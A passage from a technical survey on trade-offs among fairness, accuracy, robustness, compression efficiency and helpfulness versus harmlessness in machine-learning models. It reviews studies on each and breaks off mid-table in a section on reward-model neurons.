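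Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint recovers the best rule when the other group is large enough and the true outcomes aren't too noisy. They also assume unlimited data, equal base rates and equally predictable groups. Demographic parity recovers the best rule under narrower conditions. The fair classifier looks less accurate on the biased records, so the bank can't use them to confirm the improvement and needs outside evidence that the records are biased.

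Such evidence exists for some crimes. Blum and Stangl cite research in which groups with similar rates of offending had very different arrest rates. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses causal methods to look for bias in the COMPAS data and concludes that fairness constraints don't reduce the kind of accuracy that matters there. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), wrong labels harmed fairness considerably more than having too few records from the disadvantaged group.

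Scarce data can also make a classifier unfair. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) fits a curve to each group's error as the training set grows. Suppose the error in both groups follows 10% + 200%/√n, where n is the number of records from that group. A group with 10,000 records has an error of 12%, and a group with 400 has 20%. The error levels off at 10% for both groups, so enough additional records from the smaller group would remove almost the whole difference without harming the larger group.

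If one group's learning curve levels off higher than another's, more records of the same kind won't close the gap, but better measurements might. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) argues that the observed conflict between accuracy and equal opportunity can arise because the data are more informative about some groups than others.

Property tax is the largest practical example. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* analyses 26 million US home sales and defines unfairness as taxing cheap homes at a higher share of their value than expensive ones. If a model can't distinguish a $100,000 house from a $300,000 house, it may value both at $200,000, which doubles the tax on the first and cuts the tax on the second by a third. Adding a feature such as floor area moves both estimates towards the true prices. In simulated assessments, gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more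 than 99% of the time. This is consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theorem because the two results use different definitions of fairness. A perfect valuation is also perfectly fair under the property tax definition, but a perfect classifier has a parity gap whenever base rates differ.

### Estimating the best achievable curve

If fairness training makes a classifier less accurate, its developer will want to know whether a better method could have avoided the loss. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest error that any classifier could achieve at each level of fairness. The estimate requires only each person's group and a soft label, which is the probability that someone with that person's features qualifies.

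Without a fairness requirement, the best classifier approves everyone whose soft label is at least one half. Its chance of being wrong about a person with soft label c is the smaller of c and 1 − c. If the bank's scores are the true probabilities, this chance averages 17.4%, and no classifier with the same information could have a lower error rate.

Under a limit on the parity gap, the best classifier uses a separate threshold for each group:

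- 1/2 + λ/(2π₁) for the group it would otherwise approve more often
- 1/2 − λ/(2π₀) for the other group

Here π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population, and λ is the increase in error that the developer accepts per unit reduction in the gap. The smaller group's threshold moves further because each decision changes its approval rate by more. In the bank's example, both shares are one half, and λ = 0.05 gives thresholds of 55% for men and 45% for women. At this λ, offering the card to a man with a score of 55% is as good as refusing him, so the bank can reach parity by refusing some men with that score.

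To find the error for a given fairness limit, Sharma and colleagues use one part of the data to estimate the group shares and a second part to estimate the error and gap:

1. Choose a value of λ and compute the two thresholds.
2. Estimate the error rate and the gap with those thresholds.
3. Raise λ if the gap is above the limit, or lower it if the gap is below, and repeat.

Repeating the search with different limits traces the curve. On simulated data, photographs and census records, the curve had lower error than the fair classifiers it was compared with. The exception was a method that computes a different lower bound for demographic parity, and that bound may not be achievable. Many of the other methods had error well above the curve even without a fairness requirement, so some of their error was unrelated to fairness.

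A network's distance from the true curve is the avoidable part of its error. The curve rises as the limit tightens, and no training method can avoid that increase with the same features, though better features could lower the whole curve. But the guarantees assume exact probabilities, and the soft labels for the census records were estimates from a logistic regression. The method also treats biased labels as correct.

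The same kind of thresholds can adjust a classifier after training. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) describes a method that lets a developer meet a stricter fairness limit by searching for new thresholds instead of retraining. Applying thresholds to an ordinary network often reduces accuracy more than training for fairness does. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the network to place its features near the decision boundary of the fairest classifier, so that slightly relaxing the limit recovers more accuracy. On real data sets, their method did better than thresholds on an ordinary network and about as well as methods that retrain for every limit.

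### Accuracy, robustness and parity in one network

Rivas and Frank's census experiment, from the first section, covers all three objectives. They trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units on 45,222 records. Neither model received a person's sex as an input. The researchers used it only to compute the fairness loss and to compare men with women afterwards. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds, each with new starting weights and a new split of the records into training and test sets.

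The attacker could shift each of the six numerical fields by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The fairness loss was the squared difference in average predictions. During training, an augmented Lagrangian kept this loss within the budget on attacked records.

Robust training without a budget kept the parity gap from widening much under attack, but hardly reduced it on normal inputs. In the network trained only for accuracy, the strongest attack widened the gap from 18.6 to 24.2 points. In the network trained on attacked records, the gap was 18.3 points on normal inputs and 18.9 under attack. The small reduction is unsurprising because the robust training loss did not penalise differences between groups.

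The table shows results for the robustly trained network under the strongest attack, for each budget. The equal opportunity gap is the share of high-earning men that the network identified as high earners, minus the same share for women.

| Fairness budget | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 18.9 points | +9.9 points |
| 0.025 | 73.1% | 14.8 points | +1.8 points |
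| 0.020 | 72.1% | 12.2 points | −3.3 points |
| 0.015 | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |
| 0.010 | 69.9% | 7.3 points | −14.3 points |
| 0.005 | 67.0% | 2.9 points | −22.5 points |

A budget of 0.015 halved the parity gap and lowered balanced accuracy by 3.1 points. Tighter budgets lost more accuracy for each point they took off the gap. The loosest budget narrowed the gap by 4.1 points and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, while tightening the budget from 0.010 to 0.005 narrowed the gap by another 4.4 points and lowered accuracy by another 2.9. The tightest budget brought the logistic regression's gap close to zero, but its balanced accuracy fell to 59%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

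Tightening the budget also reversed the equal opportunity gap, as in the credit card example. On normal inputs, a budget of 0.015 reduced the share of men whom the network predicted to be high earners from 26.7% to 20.3%, and raised the share of women from 8.4% to 10.3%. Most of the improvement in parity therefore came from fewer positive predictions for men. Among actual high earners, the share that the network identified fell from 63% to 52% for men and rose from 55% to 61% for women.

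Rivas and Frank explain the reversal by splitting the parity gap into three terms. With men as group 0 and women as group 1,

parity gap = p₀ × (equal opportunity gap) + (1 − p₀)(FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (p₀ − p₁)(TPR₁ − FPR₁),

where TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. The last term is positive if more men than women qualify and the classifier does better than chance for women. In the credit card example it is about 10 points. To bring the parity gap to zero, at least one of the other terms must become negative, so the classifier has to find a smaller share of qualified men than of qualified women, or wrongly approve a smaller share of unqualified men.

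They also prove that a parity gap of zero is compatible with any equal opportunity gap, even if base rates are equal. Suppose half of each group qualifies, and the classifier approves 80% of qualified people in one group, 80% of unqualified people in the other, and nobody else. Both groups have an approval rate of 40%, but the rates for qualified people are 80% and 0%. Replacing 80% with any other percentage t gives a gap of t, and swapping the groups reverses its sign. No sensible classifier would behave like this, but checking only the groups' overall approval rates would not detect one that did.

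The experiment used only two small models, one data set and three seeds. The equal opportunity gap varied by about 5 points between runs, so the budget at which it changes sign is uncertain. Rivas and Frank tracked the gap across budgets for each combination of model, seed and attack strength, and it changed sign in 18 of the 24 combinations.

The training attack was also weak. It took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so it never moved a field by more than 0.1 standard deviations, a third of the nominal limit. The test attack could use the full 0.3, but it had only one random starting point and was designed to cause errors, not to widen the gap between men and women. A stronger attack might produce lower accuracy or larger gaps.

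### Uneven robustness across classes

Research on fairness in robust image classifiers often compares output classes, such as cats and cars, instead of groups of people. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The table shows error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

| Class | Ordinary training, normal images | Adversarial training, normal images | Adversarial training, attacked images |
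|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

On normal images, adversarial training widened the difference in error between cats and cars from 9.5 points to 28.7. Much of this increase comes from enlarging the existing difference, since the error roughly tripled for both classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) likewise finds that ordinary networks have differences between classes and that adversarial training tends to increase them.

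Xu and colleagues explain the effect with two bell-shaped classes of unequal width. If the easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the most accurate threshold is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. An attacker who can move each input by 1 effectively shifts the means to −1 and 1, so the most robust threshold is 0.24. On unchanged inputs, that threshold lowers the easy class's error to 1.3% and raises the hard class's to 18.9%.

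*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) audited 17 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that cats were the least robust class in 76% of them. This suggests that the weakness comes largely from the images and not from one training method. The more robust classifiers tended to have larger differences in robustness between classes, although these differences can grow simply because all the scores are higher.

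Xu and colleagues try to reduce the differences by limiting how far each class's error may exceed the average. Perfect accuracy would satisfy all of these limits, so this kind of fairness doesn't inherently conflict with accuracy as demographic parity does. But equal accuracy across classes doesn't guarantee equal treatment of people. A classifier can be equally accurate on high and low earners overall while identifying a much larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women.

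A loss of accuracy on one class can fall unevenly on groups. On normal inputs, Rivas and Frank's logistic regression identified 62% of high-earning men and 49% of high-earning women without robust training, and 58% and 40% with it. The parity gap fell by half a point, while the equal opportunity gap grew from 12 points to 17. In the network, the shares fell by only 1.7 points for men and 2.5 for women, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

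## Accuracy and efficiency

The bank's fourth objective is a network that uses little memory and runs quickly. The developer can optimize for this during training, alongside the other losses, or compress the network afterward. Compression often leaves average accuracy almost unchanged, but the decisions it changes may be concentrated on particular people or questions.

### Efficiency as a training loss

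The obvious measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero weights. Like an approval rate, this count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't lower it directly. The usual substitute is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimizing this sum pushes every weight towards zero equally hard, so weights that contribute little to accuracy end up at or near zero, but it also shrinks the weights that matter, which penalizing the count would not.

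Another substitute multiplies each weight by a gate between 0 and 1 and penalises the sum of the gates. An S-shaped curve sets each gate, and the developer makes the curve steeper during training until nearly every gate is close to 0 or 1.

Pruning sets weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, often in stages during training so that the remaining weights can adjust. Some researchers also prune because they hope a sparser network will be easier to understand.

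Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher gives a loan applicant a 55% chance of repaying, the student learns that the case is borderline, which the record "repaid" would not show. A student that closely copies an unfair teacher will also be unfair.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, so a 4-bit weight is a whole number from −8 to 7 multiplied by a shared step size s:

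ŵ = s × clip(round(w/s), −8, 7),

where "clip" replaces anything outside the range with the nearest end of it. Here are four weights with s = 0.13:

| Original weight | Weight divided by s | Stored number | Weight after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 2.38 | 2 | 0.26 |
| −0.12 | −0.92 | −1 | −0.13 |
| 0.04 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 6.92 | 7 | 0.91 |

A step of 0.10 would store the first weight more accurately, as 0.30. But the last weight would then need the number 9, so clipping would reduce it to 0.70.

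Suppose these are the weights of a linear loan classifier that approves scores above zero. An applicant with inputs (1, 2, 1, −0.1) scores 0.02 with the original weights and −0.09 with the rounded ones, so rounding turns an approval into a refusal. An applicant with inputs (1, 0, 0, 1) scores 1.21 before rounding and 1.17 after, so the bank approves this applicant either way. Small rounding errors therefore matter mostly for applicants whose scores are near the threshold.

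Quantisation-aware training computes the loss with the rounded weights, so the network can adapt to them. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the backward calculation skips the rounding step, a method called the straight-through estimator. The updates go to a full-precision copy of the weights. When the updates raise the first weight above 0.325, its stored number changes from 2 to 3.

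The number of bits also needs a smooth substitute. In *When Bits Break Recourse*, Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026) give each layer trainable probabilities of using 2, 3, 4 or 8 bits, and penalise the expected number. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected number is 4.4 bits per weight, and shifting probability from 8 bits to 4 lowers it smoothly. At the end of training, each layer keeps its most probable number of bits.

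### Compression after training

Many developers compress a finished network without retraining it. Typical methods choose which weights to set to zero, or how to round them, so that each layer's outputs stay close to the originals on a small calibration sample. These methods don't account for the fairness loss or the attacked inputs, so a network that met its fairness budget before compression may exceed it afterwards. Compressing during training has the same weakness if the training loss measures only accuracy.

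*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared several methods on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The last column shows how many school mathematics problems each version solved.

| Version | Size | Tokens per second | Time to compress | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0 GB | 41,498 | – | 76.8% |
| Half the weights pruned, anywhere | 15.0 GB | 42,337 | 41 seconds | 19.5% |
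| Two in every four weights pruned | 15.0 GB | 71,194 | 41 seconds | 4.4% |
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | 5.4 GB | 41,562 | 10 minutes | 71.6% |
| Distilled to half the size | 8.5 GB | 68,595 | about 120 hours | 51.6% |

Pruning half the weights saved no memory and made the model only 2% faster, because standard software stores and multiplies zeros like any other number. The speed improved further only when the zeros followed a regular pattern that the chip could skip. Memory and time measured on the actual hardware are better metrics for efficiency than the share of zero weights.

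The model with half its weights removed, with no restriction on their position, kept 84% of its score on multiple-choice knowledge tests but only a quarter of its score on mathematics problems. The calibration sample explains part of the larger loss in mathematics. In tests of a different pruning method, von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text in the sample with reasoning problems, and the share of mathematics problems solved rose from 36.9% to 55%.

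### Errors concentrated on a few inputs

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues gave early evidence that pruning affects some inputs much more than others. They trained 30 networks on ImageNet for each level of pruning, and tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of 30 unpruned networks.

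| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images with a new answer, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

At a 5% significance level, chance alone would make about 50 of 1,000 classes appear affected. The results for 16-bit weights and 30% pruning are therefore barely distinguishable from noise, but those for heavier pruning are far above it. The classes that got worse lost more accuracy on average than the others gained.

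The images whose answers changed after pruning were already hard to classify. On a sample of those that changed when 90% of the weights were removed, unpruned networks were right only 40% of the time. People who examined such images judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, so some of the apparent errors aren't real mistakes. But heavy pruning also made networks less robust to ordinary image damage. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy on images with one kind of noise was 40% lower than an unpruned network's on the same images.

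A follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), compared the effects of pruning across groups of people, using networks that classify celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, and blond women 14%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which networks mislabelled people as blond rose by 50% for men and 6% for women.

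These are relative increases from low starting points. For men, the rate rose from 0.9% to about 1.4%. Missed blonds were much more common. The miss rate rose from 63% to 68% for men and from 19% to 27% for women, so the equal opportunity gap narrowed slightly, from about 44 points to 41. Pruning increased errors for both groups, but whether it increased unfairness depends on the metric.

Later research mostly supports a distinction between light and heavy compression. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites work in which moderate pruning of image models didn't necessarily increase bias but high sparsity did. It also cites two direct comparisons on language models that found pruning riskier than quantisation.

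### Language models and ambiguous questions

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested whether language models still avoid guessing about people after being quantised. They used 12,148 questions that can't be answered from the information given, so the correct answer is always "unknown". For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man, and the question might be which of them is bad with computers.

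They put each question to three models five times at each of five precisions, from 16 bits down to 3. A question counted as unbiased if the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer, and as newly biased if the compressed model gave it at least once. The table shows the share of unbiased questions that became biased, with the change in perplexity in brackets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely next tokens.

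| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% (−0.2%) | 1.3% (+1.5%) | 3.4% (+10.5%) | 21.1% (+83.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% (+0.05%) | 0.9% (+0.4%) | 5.6% (+2.8%) | 17.7% (+10.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% (+0.05%) | 0.3% (+0.4%) | 2.2% (+4.0%) | 6.0% (+27.5%) |

According to the paper's abstract, perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but the paper's own table, used here, shows a rise that small only for Mistral. Perplexity was a better warning than the abstract suggests, particularly for Phi, but it still poorly predicted the amount of new bias. At 3 bits, Qwen's perplexity rose more than Mistral's, but the share of its unbiased questions that became biased was only about a third of Mistral's.

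Some of the change could be due to chance, because the models' answers are partly random. A model that gives the stereotyped answer 5% of the time has a 77% chance of avoiding it in five tries, and then a 23% chance of giving it at least once in the next five. Rath and Maliakkal didn't run the 16-bit models a second time to measure this. But few questions had such in-between rates, so chance is unlikely to explain the 3-bit results, though it could explain much of the change at 8 bits.

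In Rath and Maliakkal's averages, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1% as models were compressed from 16 to 3 bits, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Each question has three options, so the share of answers naming the other person must have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compressed models fall back on stereotypes, but the lost "unknown" answers were split almost equally between the two people, which looks more like a general failure to withhold judgement than a growing preference for stereotypes.

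Pruning gave clearer evidence of stereotyping in one model. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Rath and Maliakkal used the same questions and a pruning method called Wanda, which keeps a weight if its size multiplied by the typical size of its input is large. Pruning half of Mistral's weights raised its perplexity by only 3.5%, but stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%. Random guessing would give 33%. The same pruning hardly changed the share of stereotyped answers in Phi and a third model, Gemma-2-9b, although their perplexity rose by 28% and 47%. The change in perplexity was therefore a poor guide to the change in stereotyping in these models.

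Average bias scores can hide changes too. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) avoids sampling noise by using deterministic answers. Rath and Maliakkal report that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, while overall scores moved by less than 2%. The 21% may be too high, because the model that judged the responses overcounted changes on some tests.

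Von Rad and colleagues tested whether a compressed model's performance predicts its other qualities. Across 17 combinations of model and method, performance correlated strongly with truthfulness and with robustness to noisy or unfamiliar inputs. The correlations with safety (−0.04), fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) weren't significant. With only 17 combinations, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected, so fairness may still be related to performance. But a developer can't assume that a compressed model that performs well has stayed fair. One 4-bit method preserved nearly all of the knowledge score in both LLaMA (99.8%) and Qwen (99.0%), yet LLaMA's fairness score fell to 68% of its original value, while Qwen's rose to 103%.

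### Explanations that change with the weights

Quantisation may also change which parts of an input a network relies on. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared attribution maps from before and after quantisation. These maps score each part of an image by its estimated influence on the output. The study tested five image classifiers on two tasks, telling pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles. The maps came from LIME, which randomly alters the image and measures how the output changes, and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients. The table shows the average correlation between the quantised and full-precision networks' maps for the most and least stable networks.

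| Network | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.670 | 0.593 |

Rabbi and colleagues say accuracy fell only marginally, but they don't report each network's accuracy. This matters because EfficientNet-B0 may simply have quantised badly. Its confidence fell from 92% to 54% at 8 bits on the one image they show in detail.

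LIME's randomness could produce part of the effect. Two LIME maps of the same unchanged network can differ, and if two such maps of EfficientNet-B0 correlated at only 0.3, a correlation of 0.228 after quantisation would be little evidence that quantisation had an effect. Rabbi and colleagues do not report a repeat run on the unchanged network or say whether they used the same random alterations each time. DenseNet161's high correlation shows that LIME can be stable, but not that it is stable for every network. Grad-CAM has no comparable randomness, and its maps of EfficientNet-B0 changed too, so noise in LIME is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

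They also tested whether the maps identified regions that affect the output. They removed the highest-scoring regions and measured the fall in confidence, and also added those regions back to a blurred image. EfficientNet-B0's Grad-CAM maps did at least as well on this combined test after quantisation as before, so the new maps may describe the quantised network reasonably well even though they differ from the old ones. An auditor explaining the deployed network should examine the compressed version, because maps of the original may not apply to it.

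### Advice to rejected applicants

A bank may tell a rejected applicant what would change its decision, such as a higher income or a smaller loan. Researchers call this recourse. Since the advice describes the smallest sufficient change, an applicant who follows it usually ends up just above the threshold, where rounding the model's weights can easily reverse the decision.

Yahyati and colleagues measured how often advice computed on a full-precision network failed on its quantised version. These are their results on census records, where the favourable outcome is a prediction of high income. The last column shows how much more effort the smallest sufficient change came to require, as estimated by a formula.

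| Network | Accuracy | Advice that fails | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 85.8% | – | – |
| 4-bit, quantisation-aware training | 85.6% | 16.3% | 21.8% |
| Bits chosen per layer for accuracy | 85.7% | 12.1% | 16.2% |
| Bits chosen per layer, with a recourse loss | 85.7% | 6.1% | 7.1% |

The method in the last row minimises the average of

L(f_q(x), y) + η L(f_q(x + δ), y*) + λ × (expected bits),

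where f_q is the quantised network, y the correct label and y* the favourable outcome. The change δ is the advice, which a few gradient steps on the full-precision network produce. The second term penalises the quantised network if it would still reject someone who followed that advice. Removing this term raised the failure rate to 12.0% and left accuracy the same.

Yahyati and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees advice will still work after quantisation. If quantisation changes each outcome's score by at most ε, the favourable outcome stays ahead whenever it led by more than 2ε, because its score can fall by at most ε and any other outcome's score can rise by at most ε. Their method increased the share of advice that met this condition from 71% to 86%, and none of that advice failed.

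The bank could also compute the advice on the quantised network, which would make the advice valid for that network. This wouldn't help applicants who received advice before the bank compressed its network, and the smallest sufficient change could still be larger than before.

Compression after training can also account for other objectives. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a term to the formula that decides which weights to prune. The term is based on differences between paired inputs. In nine language models, this improved results on two bias tests without worsening perplexity. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts each layer's quantisation settings to restore safe behaviour that a language model lost during fine-tuning for a particular use.

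## Helpfulness and harmlessness in language models

A language model first learns to predict text, and fine-tuning then turns it into an assistant. Developers usually want the assistant to be helpful, which means doing what the user asks, and harmless, which means not helping with things like building weapons. The two objectives conflict most directly when a user makes a dangerous request, because the most helpful answer is also the most harmful.

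### From preferences to rewards

Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, so developers collect comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, then learns to give the better answer a higher score. Its loss for one comparison is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the other answer, and σ the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

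In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then learns to write answers that score well. It maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a copy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved from the copy's, and β sets the price of moving. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this fact to skip the reward model and train the assistant on the comparisons themselves.

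### Combining the rewards

The simplest way to cover both objectives is to pool the comparisons about helpfulness with those about harmlessness and train one reward model on all of them. The proportion of each kind of comparison then determines the trade-off.

A developer who has a separate reward model for each objective can combine the rewards in a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, write the weights into the prompt, so that one assistant offers many trade-offs, much as MOSEL does for classifiers. They found that an earlier method of this kind often produced answers with similar rewards under different weights, so changing the weights had a limited effect. Their method adds a loss that makes each answer less likely under other weights.

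Safe RLHF (2023) uses a limit instead. It trains a cost model that gives unsafe answers a cost above zero, and maximises the helpfulness reward while keeping the cost at or below zero. A multiplier enforces the limit, as in the budget methods described earlier. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) explains that subtracting a fixed penalty C from the reward of every unsafe answer leads to the same solution when C grows without bound.

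Suppose a model gives two answers to a dangerous question with equal probability. The harmful answer has a reward of 2, the refusal has a reward of 1, and β is 1. Without a penalty, training raises the probability of the harmful answer to 73%. A penalty of 3 on the harmful answer lowers this to 12%, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to about 0.01%. Very large penalties make training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues get a similar effect by editing the data. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the labels. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair.

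Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of training for only one objective in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. Training on safety comparisons alone raised the share of harmless answers from 47% to 90% but lowered the assistant's win rate on helpfulness from 50% to 36%. Training on helpfulness comparisons alone raised the win rate to 68% but lowered the share of harmless answers to 30%.

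One paper argues that the prompts limit how helpful and harmless a model's answers can be at once. On prompts about dangerous topics, over 30% of the model's answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 hardly helped. The paper's remedy is to merge a dangerous request with a harmless one, so that a good answer can refuse the first and help with the second. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict unavoidably when a user asks only for bomb-making instructions, because any answer that does what the user asks is harmful, but the conflict can be avoided when the question is harmless.

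### Over-refusal and the safety tax

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Researchers measure it as the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. They usually use prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. XSTest, a common test, has 250 such prompts.

The safety tax is the ability that a model loses through safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it for reasoning as

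max(0, J_before − J_after),

where J is the model's average score on tasks such as mathematics and programming. A model that drops from 65.5% to 64.8% has a safety tax of 0.7 points. The formula doesn't count over-refusal, so a model can have no safety tax and still refuse many harmless requests.

### Reward models trained for one objective or both

If one reward model scores both objectives, the conflict may affect its scores before the assistant learns from them. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested this with six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion weights. They trained 54 reward models by training each language model separately on either helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, or both, with three random seeds for each.

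The table shows how often the models scored the right answer above the wrong one on some of the tests. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| Instructions with a misleading wrong answer (LLMBar Neighbor) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| Dangerous requests that a model should refuse (RewardBench) | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
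| Harmful requests that a model should refuse (XSTest) | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Harmless requests that a model should answer (XSTest) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

Across 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed models were about 50% accurate, compared with about 51% for the helpfulness-only models. The gap was larger on eight harmlessness tests, where the mixed models scored 61% and the harmlessness-only models scored 71%. The mixed models did particularly badly on dangerous requests.

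But the single-objective models are a poor standard for judging refusals. The harmlessness-only models almost always preferred a refusal, so they averaged 52% over the two XSTest rows, about the same as guessing. The helpfulness-only models almost always preferred an answer, so they averaged 51%. Only the mixed models, which averaged 75%, could reliably distinguish requests to refuse from requests to answer.

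Reward models trained for harmlessness also did better on some helpfulness tests, especially those with misleading wrong answers. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deception. A simpler explanation is that these models give higher scores to whichever answer looks less helpful. They would then be right when the wrong answer looks more helpful, and wrong on ordinary instructions, where they scored far below chance. They also scored 44%, below chance, on LLMBar's natural comparisons, which aren't designed to mislead.

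To measure how much the mixed models had kept, Tanwar and Atanasova computed the share of answers scored correctly by at least one single-objective model that the mixed model also scored correctly. This share averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. The measure is harsh because at least one of two models with opposite habits will almost always be right, even if neither can tell good answers from bad.

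Some of the conflict is probably avoidable. The smallest SmolLM2 model was about 6 points less accurate after mixed training than after training on either objective alone, when each model was tested on held-out comparisons of the kind it had trained on. The gap shrank to about 4 points for the middle size and 1 point for the largest. The three GPT-2 models showed no such trend, so model size may not be the whole explanation.

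### Inside the reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the source of the conflict in the models' neurons, the individual numbers in a layer's activations. Their method had five stages:

1. Run each single-objective model on comparisons for its own objective and record every neuron's average activation.
2. List the 10% of neurons with the highest averages.
3. Set the listed neurons to zero and repeat the tests, a procedure called ablation.
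4. Find the neurons that appear on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness list, and ablate these shared neurons in the mixed model. Do the same for the neurons on only one list.
5. Copy activations from each single-objective model into the same neurons of the mixed model, a procedure called patching, and compare the effects.

Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness-only models lowered their accuracy on XSTest's harmful requests from 98.7% to 71.2% and raised it on the harmless requests from 5.8% to 32.8%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons promote harmlessness and often suppress helpfulness.

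However, both results moved towards 50%, as they would if ablation only made the scores less reliable. On tests that compare two answers, every change of more than 10 points in the single-objective models was also towards 50%. The scores of good and bad answers moved closer together too. Ablating randomly chosen neurons did less damage, so the listed neurons do matter, but this test doesn't show that they suppress the other objective.

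About half of the neurons on the two lists were on both. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while ablating the neurons that were on only one list lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared neurons are important, but they may not be specific to these objectives, because a neuron that is highly active on all text would also appear on both lists.

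Patching is a more direct test of whether the objectives compete. All three kinds of model start from the same pre-trained network, so a given neuron should have a similar role in each. If the shared neurons represent something useful for both objectives, copying them from either single-objective model should change the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction. Tanwar and Atanasova scored each pair of patches +1 if their effects were in the same direction, −1 if they were in opposite directions and 0 if neither patch had an effect.

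| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
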